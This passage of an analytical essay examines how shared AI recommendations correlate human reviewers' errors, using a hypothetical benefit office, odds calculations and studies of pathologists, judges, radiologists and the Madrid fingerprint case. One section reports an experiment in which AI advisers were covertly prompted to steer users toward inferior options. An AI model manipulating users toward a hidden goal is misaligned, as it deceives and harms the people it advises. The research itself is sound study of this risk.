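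The trial has other limits. The agent's hidden instructions probably made it argue harder for one side than it otherwise would have. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. People may also defer more readily when both answers are defensible than when one is wrong, though this difference may be small, since Skitka's students often obeyed directives that their own gauges contradicted.

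### Advice that favors a worse option

Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues tested how people respond when an AI adviser promotes an option that is clearly worse than another. They published the experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026, and Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes it. The 233 participants considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to criticism at work. Each decision had four options, one designed to be the best. Participants rated the options, talked to the adviser for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

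One adviser was neutral. Another had a hidden goal in its prompt, scored as 100 points if the user ended up preferring a particular inferior option, 50 for any other inferior option, and 0 for the best one. A third had the same goal and a set of established influence tactics.

The advisers with hidden goals multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight. A fivefold increase in the odds is a smaller increase in the share of people, for example from 10% to about 36%. In percentage points, the shift reached 38 for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. Both are well below the 72 points in the analyst trial, but the two experiments measured different things. Sabour's participants stated preferences about hypothetical situations and did not produce any work with the adviser's help.

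For financial decisions, most participants called even the advisers with hidden goals helpful (86.8% and 78.9%, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser). Some said, unprompted, that they suspected an ulterior motive. The influence tactics did not reliably add to the effect of arguing for the wrong option.

A recommender can promote a bad option without anyone intending it. If the benefit office's program gives fluent reasons for refusing seasonal workers, the office's reviewers may find it as helpful as Sabour's participants found their advisers. A staff satisfaction survey would then not reveal the problem.

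### Partial reliance among pathologists

The follow rate treats reliance as all or nothing, but someone who estimates a quantity can move part of the way toward a recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* measured this with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half the images, they had only ten seconds.

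Whether an estimate is above or below 25% can determine if a sample is suitable for genetic testing, so the researchers counted how often experts switched from one side of 25% to the other to agree with the AI. This happened in 67 of 560 aided estimates. Experts switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one in 29 cases, and from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 38. The study's headline automation bias rate of 7% comes from those 38 cases and is in line with the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies.

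The 7% can't be compared directly with the much higher follow rate in the analyst trial because the two have different denominators. An expert can switch from a right answer to a wrong one only when her first answer is right and the AI's is wrong. In the benefit office, that happens on 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of claims. With a follow rate of 0.7, reviewers would give up a right answer on only 5.6% of all claims, so a single-digit rate on this measure is compatible with heavy reliance on the AI.

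It is also compatible with light reliance, and the researchers had the impression that the pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted them. Some of the 67 changes may not be due to the AI. People seldom give the same number when they estimate the same image twice, and the study had no group that repeated the task without help.

In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. According to the study, people typically move only about 30% of the way toward advice, while a study of general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with AI help found about 54%.

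Partial reliance also correlates people's errors. If each expert gives weight *v* to her own estimate and *w* to the AI's, the AI's error enters every expert's answer with weight *w*. Suppose all the original errors are independent and equally variable. Then the correlation between two experts' final errors is

ρ = w² / (v² + w²)

With weights of 0.55 and 0.44, this gives a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine experts worth about 2.2 independent ones, the same as nine reviewers in the benefit office. This can happen even if no expert adopts the AI's number outright. The pathologists' errors were probably already correlated, so the calculation shows how much correlation the AI alone could create, not the actual total.

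As in Skitka's experiment, the AI helped on average. The experts' mean distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But at the 25% line, which mattered for the testing decision, 38 changes did harm and 29 helped, so those decisions got worse overall.

### People who resist recommendations

Other research has found that people sometimes ignore advice that would have helped them. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had participants choose whether to base a bonus on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and seen its errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster.

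The same researchers later found, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A small adjustment makes people feel that the forecast is theirs, but it leaves most of the model's error in place, so an institution that allows such adjustments may still see correlated errors.

Researchers have observed resistance outside the laboratory in American courts, where many judges see a risk score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another offense. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson examined a Kentucky law that required judges to consider these scores when setting bail. The law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people they released, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.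 In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that scores influenced sentences in Virginia, but that judges appeared to use them less over time and were often lenient with young defendants whom the tool rated as high-risk.

In *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (2023), Kosuke Imai, Zhichao Jiang and colleagues report an experiment in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. The court gave the judge an algorithmic risk assessment in randomly selected cases and withheld it in the others. Providing it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

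In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), Heleen van der Sijs, Jos Aarts and colleagues reviewed studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so a high override rate can result from too many false alarms rather than from doctors reasoning independently about each alert.

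These tools are older and simpler than the agent in the analyst trial, which may explain some of the difference. A risk score is a number that a judge can easily set aside. The agent gave reasons, did the work, and stated its preference when the analyst had to choose. Judges also see similar cases every day and have settled habits, while most of the analysts had no view when the agent offered one. Resistance to risk scores may therefore not carry over to an agent that drafts the decision.

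### Where people override

A high override rate does not by itself reduce correlated errors. If reviewers reject good recommendations and accept bad ones, they keep the program's mistakes and add their own. The table below compares three offices whose reviewers all follow the program on 70% of claims and judge the rest for themselves. The first office is the running example. In the second, reviewers reject bad recommendations more often than good ones, as in the earlier example of selective distrust. In the third, they reject good recommendations more often than bad ones.

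| Follow rate on bad recommendations | Follow rate on good recommendations | One reviewer wrong | Majority of nine wrong | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 13% | 9.6% | 0.39 |
| 40% | 73% | 10% | 5.5% | 0.22 |
| 90% | 68% | 15% | 10.0% | 0.52 |

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations, and that most did no better than if they had overridden them at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic events.

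Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied child welfare workers who used a risk score to help screen calls to a child abuse hotline. A technical fault had caused the system to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that the workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family and could notice when the score didn't fit it.

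The third office behaves as psychologists would expect if people accept advice when it confirms a stereotype. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this *selective adherence*, and *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports their tests of it in the Netherlands. In an experiment with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not appear in another experiment with 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the officials were more alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm that treated families unfairly in childcare benefit cases.

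None of the three experiments found that people followed an algorithm more than a human expert who gave the same advice. This is evidence against the idea that officials are especially deferential to machines, but people might still follow both kinds of adviser often. An algorithm can advise every official in the country, while a human expert usually advises a few colleagues, and this difference matters most for correlated errors.

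Selective adherence would also concentrate the errors on particular claimants. Suppose the program wrongly recommends refusing two claims, and reviewers follow the recommendation 90% of the time for a claimant who fits a stereotype and 50% of the time for one who doesn't. Each reviewer wrongly refuses the first claim with probability 0.92 and the second with probability 0.60. A panel of nine refuses the first claimant almost every time and the second about 73% of the time. The average follow rate on these two claims is still 0.7, so auditors who checked only the average would miss the difference.

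Published override rates also need careful interpretation because reviewers who judge for themselves often match the recommendation anyway. At a follow rate of 0.7, the benefit office would see reviewers decide against the recommendation on only about 8% of claims. At 0.375, the threshold at which a large panel stops being able to correct the program's mistakes, it would see about 16%. Readers may take that 16% as strong evidence of independent thinking if they don't know that it corresponds to the threshold.

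### What raises or lowers reliance

Time pressure made the pathologists rely more on the AI. The weight they gave its estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight they gave their own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Under the same simple assumptions as before, this raises the correlation between two experts' errors from 0.34 to 0.48. They wrongly crossed the 25% line just as often with the clock as without it, but in those cases their estimates were off by an average of 28 points instead of 19. Earlier research on time pressure is mixed, and *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which people relied less on automation when time was short. A ten-second countdown is also a crude substitute for a heavy caseload, which may wear people down over weeks.

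The evidence on expertise is less consistent. The pathologists were grouped into four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, and reliance on the AI fell slightly with each step up. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used an AI agent to complete a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, and finished less as a result. However, IT之家 reports that in the trial of causal-inference practitioners, the agent's influence did not reliably fall with experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI.

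One possible explanation is that expertise was of little use for the trial's decisions. An expert can see that a solution is invalid, but knowledge of statistics alone does not settle whether a cooperative should prioritize yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate effect of experience. An institution would be unwise to assume that senior staff will resist a recommender when several answers are reasonable.

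Confidence can also mislead. The pathologists were more confident with the AI than without it (3.6 versus 3.3 on a five-point scale), and they relied on it more for the estimates they felt surest about. Those who had been confident in their unaided estimates relied on it slightly less. An office that seeks second opinions only when its reviewers are unsure would therefore tend to miss the cases in which the AI had made them feel sure.

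People are probably also more likely to follow a recommendation when disagreeing takes more effort. The hotline staff sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to override a score, but could accept it with no extra effort. An analyst who rejects an agent's method may have to ask for new code, check it and explain the change. Iqbal's experts left work unfinished because they spent time checking, and an employer who measured only output would have rated them below colleagues who had checked less.

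## How much agreement is worth as evidence

Suppose a manager at the benefit office opens a disputed file and finds that five reviewers have refused the claim. She did not watch them work, and she might reason like this:

1. Five competent people reached the same conclusion.
2. Competent people rarely all make the same mistake.
3. The conclusion is therefore almost certain.

This is a good argument when people judge separately. In the running example, its first premise is true, since each aided reviewer is right on 87% of claims, but the argument fails on its second premise because the reviewers don't err independently. If they did, five of them would all be wrong on about one claim in 27,000. With a shared program and a follow rate of 0.7, all five are wrong on about one claim in 39.

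The manager needs to compare how often five reviewers agree on a wrong refusal with how often they agree on a right one. A rate of one in 39 may be low, but it doesn't give her that comparison, which is easier to make in odds.

### Five refusals in odds

Odds of 9 to 1 in favor of a refusal mean that it has a 90% chance of being right. New evidence multiplies the odds by a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the refusal is right divided by the probability if it is wrong. We assume that, before anyone reads the file, the claim is as likely to deserve a refusal as a grant, so the odds start at 1 to 1.

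An aided reviewer refuses 87% of the claims that deserve it and 13% of those that don't. One refusal therefore multiplies the odds that a claim deserves refusal by 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7. If the five refusals were independent, together they would multiply the odds by about 13,400. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the same rule as a probability. If *K* independent advisers are each right with probability *p* and wrong with probability *q*, a unanimous panel is right with probability 1/(1 + (*q*/*p*)^*K*). For these five reviewers, the formula gives 99.99%.

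The correct calculation treats the claims that the program gets right separately from those it gets wrong. A reviewer is right 94% of the time in the first case and 24% of the time in the second, so

P(five refuse | refusal is right) = 0.9 × 0.94⁵ + 0.1 × 0.24⁵ ≈ 0.661

P(five refuse | refusal is wrong) = 0.1 × 0.76⁵ + 0.9 × 0.06⁵ ≈ 0.0254

The ratio is about 26 to 1. The manager who assumed independence would expect about one unanimous refusal in 13,000 to be wrong, but the real figure is one in 27. If every reviewer always followed the program, she would learn from their refusals only what the program had recommended, and the odds would be the program's 9 to 1 regardless of how many reviewers signed.

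| Reviewers who agree | Odds if the manager assumes independence | Real odds at a follow rate of 0.7 | Real odds if everyone follows | Odds for unaided reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 45 | 13 | 9 | 16 |
| 3 | 300 | 17 | 9 | 64 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 21 | 9 | 256 |
| 5 | 13,400 | 26 | 9 | 1,024 |

One aided reviewer is better evidence than one unaided reviewer, but two unaided reviewers who agree are better evidence than two aided ones who do. The second aided refusal roughly doubles the odds because it makes it less likely that the first was one person's slip. After that, the manager can be fairly sure what the program recommended, so each further refusal raises the odds by only about a quarter.

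Shared recommendations also make unanimity more common. Five independent reviewers, each 87% accurate, would all agree on about 50% of claims, while the five who share a program all agree on about 69%. The manager therefore sees more unanimous files than she would from an independent panel, and each is weaker evidence that the decision is right.

The starting odds matter too. If only one claim in ten deserves a refusal, the odds start at 1 to 9, and five aided refusals raise them to just 2.9 to 1. About a quarter of the office's unanimous refusals would then be wrong. The manager, assuming the refusals were independent, would put the odds at almost 1,500 to 1.

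The odds of 1,024 to 1 for unaided reviewers are a best case, because they assume that reviewers never find the same claims hard. In the earlier example, one claim in five is hard. If unaided reviewers err on 40% of hard claims and 15% of easy ones, agreement among five gives odds of about 176 to 1. If they err on 60% and 10%, the odds fall to about 30 to 1, barely better than the aided panel's. Switching the program off therefore won't produce odds of a thousand to one from five reviewers who all struggle with the same claims.

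### What one more opinion adds

Suppose the manager has seen the program's recommendation to refuse, so the odds are 9 to 1, and she can ask one more person. How much evidence that person's agreement adds depends on whether they have also seen the recommendation.

A reviewer who judges claims without seeing the recommendation refuses 80% of those that deserve refusal and 20% of those that don't. Her refusal multiplies the odds that a claim deserves refusal by 4, from 9:1 to 36:1. A reviewer who has seen the recommendation agrees with it 94% of the time when it is right and 76% of the time when it is wrong. His refusal multiplies the odds by 0.94/0.76, or about 1.24, which raises them to about 11:1.

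If five reviewers who have seen the program's answer agree with it, the odds rise from 9 to 1 to 26 to 1, the same figure as before. If just one reviewer who hasn't seen the answer agrees with it, they rise to 36 to 1. At this follow rate, it takes seven agreements from reviewers who have seen the answer to outweigh one from a reviewer who hasn't.

Unlike agreement, disagreement keeps its value as evidence when reviewers have seen the recommendation. Such a reviewer rejects the recommendation 6% of the time when it is right and 24% of the time when it is wrong, so a rejection divides the odds that it is right by 4, just as a blind reviewer's rejection would. In this model, a reviewer who follows the program always agrees with it, so a dissenter must have judged the claim for herself. If four reviewers refuse a claim and one would grant it, the odds in favor of refusal are only about 5 to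 1, which is lower than the odds from the program's recommendation alone.

A manager who assumed independence would badly misjudge this 4–1 split. In an independent panel whose members are equally accurate, only the margin matters, because each vote for one side cancels one for the other. In an example from Sasahara and colleagues, fourteen advisers are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. A 4–1 vote has a margin of three, so the manager would put the odds that the majority is right at about 300 to 1.

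An institution can also go wrong when it uses agreement to judge its staff. Berger and colleagues point out that when nobody knows the right answers, similarity to others' decisions can stand in for accuracy, since accurate people agree with each other more often. In the benefit office, a reviewer who always follows the program matches a typical colleague on 92% of claims, and one who never looks at it matches on 72%. Similarity ranks the two correctly by individual accuracy, since the follower is right on 90% of claims and the other reviewer on 80%. But the follower's agreement adds no evidence that the program's recommendation is right, while the other reviewer's agreement multiplies the odds that it is right by 4. A manager who promoted people for agreeing with their colleagues would gradually lose the reviewers whose agreement provides evidence.

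### The second copy of the newspaper

Philosophers have long argued about how much weight a dependent opinion deserves. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein compares checking a memory of a train timetable against the same memory to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

If a second reviewer copies the program's recommendation, their agreement can show that the first reviewer didn't click the wrong button. It gives no reason to think the recommendation was correct, just as a second copy of a newspaper could reveal a misprint in the first but wouldn't confirm the story.

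Alvin Goldman turned the point into a precise condition in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He was asking how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it helps to count how many people are on each side. His worry was a guru with a crowd of followers who believe whatever the guru believes. Goldman called a follower of this kind a *non-discriminating reflector*. If H is the claim in question, the condition is

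P(follower accepts H | source accepts H, H is true) = P(follower accepts H | source accepts H, H is false)

If a follower is equally likely to agree with the source whether the source is right or wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the follower's agreement adds no evidence beyond the source's own opinion. The odds stay the same however many such followers agree.

The condition also applies to reviewers who don't appear to defer to the program. A reviewer who rejects one in ten recommendations at random agrees with the program 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong, so his agreement also provides no evidence that the program is right. A reviewer's independence adds evidence only if he is more likely to object when the program is wrong.

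David Coady, in *When Experts Disagree* (2006), and Jennifer Lackey, in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), objected to the conclusion that people who depend on a source for their belief can be ignored. If someone got a belief entirely from a source but would have dissented had the source been wrong, their agreement is evidence, even though they did no research of their own. Lackey contrasts merely reflecting a source's view with what she calls autonomous dependence, in which a person relies on a source but assesses its reliability, watches for contrary evidence and takes responsibility for the resulting belief.

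I think the two sides are closer than they sound, because they are talking about different people.

Goldman's conclusion holds for the followers he defined, but his formula also allows for partial dependence. A follower's agreement adds some evidence if the follower is more likely to accept the source's belief when it is true than when it is false. Coady and Lackey are right that many real believers are like this. The remaining question is empirical: how well can the people in a given group tell when their source is wrong?

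A follower can also add evidence by choosing the source well. If a careful doctor trusts one laboratory over its rivals, her reliance on it is some evidence in the laboratory's favor. The reviewers at the benefit office did not choose the program, so their reliance on it adds no evidence of this kind.

The debate gives the manager a practical test for each signature: would this person have objected if the recommendation had been wrong? The answer can vary widely between offices that look alike from outside. In the three offices compared earlier, reviewers all follow the program on 70% of claims. Five who agree with a recommendation to refuse give these odds:

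| Follow rate on bad recommendations | Follow rate on good recommendations | Value of one concurrence | Odds after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | × 1.24 | 26 to 1 |
| 40% | 73% | × 1.82 | 179 to 1 |
| 90% | 68% | × 1.02 | 9.8 to 1 |

In the third office, five people have spent their time raising the odds from 9 to 9.8.

In a November 2026 essay, Foss distinguishes between many approvals and many evaluations. Five signatures on a refusal are five approvals, but the test is how many evaluations led to them. Neither the signatures nor written reasons show that number, since only 15% of the analysts in the Claude Code trial mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

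Reviewers' assurances that they would check a recommendation are weak evidence that they would do so. The pilots who obeyed a false fire message in a simulator would presumably have said beforehand that they would check it. Experts can also confirm a wrong answer without any computer advice at the time, as several examiners did with the FBI's mistaken fingerprint match after the 2004 Madrid bombings.

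### Why people count one source several times

A manager who knew all this might still get the odds wrong, because people often treat reports that share a source as independent, which economists call *correlation neglect*. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested this with participants who knew exactly how the reports were produced.

Participants estimated the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an equally reliable estimate. In one round the true number was 10 and the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. The control group saw those four numbers, whose average is 7.75. The other group saw A's estimate of 12, and then three reports that each averaged A's estimate with one of the others: 10.5, 11 and 6.

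Both groups had the same information. The second group knew A's number, so they could work out the rest. For example, if the average of 12 and B is 10.5, then B is 9. Someone who simply averages the four reports gets 9.88 and gives computer A a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%. In this round the mistake happens to produce an estimate closer to the truth, but over many rounds it makes estimates move too much with A's number.

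Enke and Zimmermann scored participants on a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the simple average of the reports. The median score was 0.68 in the second group and 0.05 in the control group. When the stakes were higher, the second group's median was still 0.65. Most people corrected for the overlap either fully or hardly at all, which the median does not show, and those with higher cognitive skills were more likely to correct for it.

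Participants made the mistake mostly because they did not notice the problem. When they had only two reports to combine, the median score fell to 0.00. When they worked with both the overlapping and the separate reports, which drew their attention to the difference, the great majority answered correctly. This is encouraging for institutions that can show managers where opinions come from. But participants had a diagram of who had told what to whom, and the manager with five signed refusals has no such diagram.

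Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil found that people make a similar mistake when reading ordinary prose in *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019). Participants read several articles that reached the same conclusion, based either on different primary sources or on a single shared one. They were about equally confident in the conclusion either way, even immediately after saying that agreement between independent sources was more believable.

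Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes challenged part of this in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus* (2022). They suspected that participants had been unsure whether the different primary sources were independent, which would make it reasonable to give them little extra weight. When they made the independence clear, people gave more weight to the real consensus. So people can use information about independence when they have it, which agrees with Enke and Zimmermann's results.

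Group discussion may not stop people from treating correlated signals as independent. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments by Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2026) in which small groups, like individuals, often made this error and struggled with potentially misleading evidence.

### Double-counting inside one person's judgment

Like the manager, a reviewer can count evidence twice. She does this whenever she has read the same document the program used and treats its recommendation as a second opinion.

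Suppose a medical report favors refusing a claim by 3 to 1, and an interview with the claimant favors granting it by 4 to 1. If the two are independent, together they favor a grant by 4 to 3. The program uses only the report, so it recommends refusal at 3 to 1. A reviewer who treats this recommendation as new evidence counts the report twice, arrives at 9 to 4 in favor of refusal, and refuses a claim that she would have granted without the program.

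Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) build a general model of this problem in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In the model, the benefit of an AI recommendation is the value of what it adds to the person's own information, minus a penalty for combining the two badly. The penalty depends on *overlap*, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. When overlap is low, people do better with the AI even if they ignore the overlap. When it is intermediate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one improves them. When it is high, the best decisions come from either the person alone or the AI alone.

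The model also implies that a better AI may not solve the problem. If the AI keeps drawing on the same pool of sources, the overlap stays roughly constant as it improves. These results assume an idealized decision-maker, so determining whether a particular office is in the harmful range requires facts from outside the model.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence. The researchers had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, since many of the conditions have no definitive test.

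The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and they moved toward its answers, but its predictions did not improve their performance on average. Radiologists did better with the predictions when the AI was confident and worse when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure but harmed the performance of those who were confident. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' assessments.

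To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the probabilities the radiologists stated with those they would have given if they had combined the evidence correctly. In the version of their model that fit best, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading and treated its prediction as independent of that reading, although both came from the same X-ray. They made this second mistake even though the researchers had told them that the AI used only the X-ray.

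In the researchers' analysis, someone who merely gives the AI too little weight still benefits from seeing it, though less than they could. But treating dependent evidence as independent can leave a person worse off than having no AI at all. Given how the radiologists behaved, the best arrangement assigned most patients to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone.

The finding that they underweighted the AI contrasts with the heavy reliance of the analysts in the Claude Code trial. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found underweighting. People in that experiment gave the AI more weight if they thought it was accurate and less if they were confident in their own first answer. When people underweight the AI, their agreement with a recommendation is stronger evidence than the follow-rate model suggests.

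But double-counting can correlate errors even among people who don't defer to the program. In the example of the medical report, the reviewer weighed all the evidence rather than simply adopting the recommendation. If the other four reviewers read the same file and reason as she does, they will all count the same misleading report twice and refuse the claim, though each could truthfully tell the manager that they had evaluated it.

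### Agreement that is too good to be true

In the cases discussed so far, each additional person who agrees raises the odds, if only slightly, but in some situations further agreement lowers them. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyzes this effect, known as the paradox of unanimity.

One of their cases is a police line-up. Drawing on an earlier experiment, they assume that a witness picks out the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and about 13% if he is innocent. They also assume that one line-up in a hundred is biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only one who fits the description. In a biased line-up, each witness picks him 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. Before any witness is called, they treat guilt and innocence as equally likely.

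With these numbers, the probability of guilt changes as follows when every witness picks the suspect:

| Witnesses, all in agreement | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 59% |

The first few identifications are good evidence of guilt. But nearly half of witnesses in a fair line-up fail to identify a guilty suspect, so the probability that ten out of ten will identify him is only about one in 700. In a biased line-up, it is about one in three. By the tenth witness, bias is the better explanation for the agreement, and identifications from a biased line-up are not evidence of guilt. Gunn and colleagues find that ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three, even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased.

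They connect this to a Talmudic rule under which the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant in a capital case if all its judges voted to convict. The rule makes sense in their model of a court with 23 judges, but they caution that real judges talked to each other and so were not independent.

The benefit office should check that the same conditions hold before copying the Sanhedrin's distrust of unanimity. The paradox arises only when a hidden fault produces more agreement than the truth does. In the follow-rate model, reviewers agree with the program more often when it is right than when it is wrong, so a unanimous file is still more likely to be correct than a split one.

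The paradox would arise in the office if the program had a different kind of fault. Suppose that on one claim in a hundred, the program recommends refusal regardless of the claim's merits and gives reasons so persuasive that every reviewer accepts them. Five refusals then give odds of about 19 to 1 instead of 26 to 1, and nine give 28 to 1 instead of 61 to 1. The odds peak at about 32 to 1 with thirteen reviewers and fall after that. If fifty reviewers all refuse, the odds are 5 to 1, lower than for a single reviewer.

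## Four cases of decisions with a common source

The benefit office is imaginary, and its program's mistakes are all unintentional. The four real cases below are more complicated. In the first, the common source of the fingerprint examiners' decisions was misleading evidence more than advice. In the second, an immigration agency deliberately changed its software's advice. In the third, landlords who use the same rent software may harm tenants without making any mistakes. The fourth, scientific reviewers' use of language models, is still developing, and researchers have begun to measure it.

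### The fingerprint from Madrid

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a bag of detonators with a fingerprint on it and sent an image of the print to the FBI. An FBI examiner marked the print's main features and searched databases of prints from more than 47 million people. The software returned lists of up to 20 candidates, ranked by similarity. The examiner concluded that the print came from the fourth candidate on one list, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon whose prints were on file from an arrest when he was a teenager.

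*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, is the official account of what followed. A retired examiner with 35 years of experience verified the match, knowing that a colleague had already made it, and the head of the unit also agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6, and a court then appointed an outside expert, who also concluded that the print was his. On the day the expert reported, Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield was released the next day after two weeks in detention, and the FBI later apologized.

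Four experienced examiners had therefore agreed on the wrong man. There is only weak evidence that automation bias caused the error. The software had ranked three people above Mayfield and left the identification to the examiner. Some members of an expert panel blamed excessive faith in the database. The Inspector General disagreed, noting that the same examiner had searched at least seven other prints from the case without declaring a match.

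The database also contributed by selecting the pair of prints that everyone then compared. Suppose one person in ten million has a finger that resembles the Madrid print as closely as Mayfield's did. (This figure is invented, since the Inspector General found no systematic study of how common such resemblances are.) If the police already suspected someone for other reasons, such a close resemblance would be strong evidence against him. But a search of 47 million innocent people would find four or five such fingers on average, and at least one about 99% of the time. Daoud's prints were not in the database, so every candidate it returned was the wrong person.

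All four examiners then studied the same misleading pair. Ten of the features they matched to Mayfield's print later turned out to match Daoud's as well. Their agreement was good evidence that the two prints looked alike, but much weaker evidence that they came from the same finger.

The examiners also made avoidable mistakes. Once they had found the real similarities, they began to see others in blurred parts of the Madrid print, because they were looking for features they had seen in Mayfield's. The whole upper left part of the Madrid print didn't fit, and they explained it away as a separate touch. Two more FBI examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences, but neither had time for a full comparison. One thought he might have mentioned his concerns in passing. Their doubts never reached the formal record, which contained only agreement.

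The Inspector General could not tell how much it mattered that the second examiner knew the first one's answer, partly because the second examiner declined an interview and had not been required to write down his reasoning. The outside expert's agreement is only weak evidence that hiding the first answer would not have prevented the error. He had no colleague to contradict, but he knew the answer because the court had appointed him to review the FBI's identification. The case doesn't show how much of the error came from the similarity of the two prints and how much came from knowing what others had concluded.

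The Spanish police, who later exposed the error, reported on April 13, more than three weeks before the arrest, that their own comparison with Mayfield's prints was negative. Two days later, FBI examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident", without having found out why the Spanish disagreed. The FBI treated the dissent as something to correct and sent an examiner to Madrid to explain the match. In the benefit office, dissent from one reviewer who has seen the recommendation cuts the odds in its favor to a quarter, which outweighs several agreements.

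By then the FBI had also learned that Mayfield was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have taken another look if the print had been matched to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from television advertisements. The FBI had investigated Mayfield only because of the fingerprint match, and what it learned about him made the match harder for examiners to doubt.

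According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), FBI examiners must now finish and record their analysis of a crime-scene print before they see anyone's known prints. This makes examiners less likely to read features of a suspect's print into the crime-scene print, but a large database can still produce a close match to the wrong person.

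### Detention software that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used software since 2012 to recommend whether to detain or release the people it arrests. Evans and Koulish (2020) were the first to obtain the algorithm and make it public, in *Manipulating Risk*. An ICE officer makes the decision, which a supervisor can overrule.

The Intercept (2020) reported, citing government records, that ICE removed the software's option to recommend bond in 2015 and its option to recommend release in 2017. The software could still recommend detention or refer a case to a supervisor, but an officer who wanted to release someone now had to do so against the recommendation or without one.

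*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025) uses the suddenness of the 2017 change to estimate its effect. Releases fell from about 10% of all decisions to about 5%. Officers followed recommendations to detain almost as often as before, even though these now included people whom the old version would have recommended for release. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the recommendation.

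Before the change, officers had rejected well over half of the software's release recommendations but almost none of its recommendations to detain. An average follow rate would hide this difference. Because of it, an administration could increase detention by changing the recommendations, but would have had much less success increasing releases the same way.

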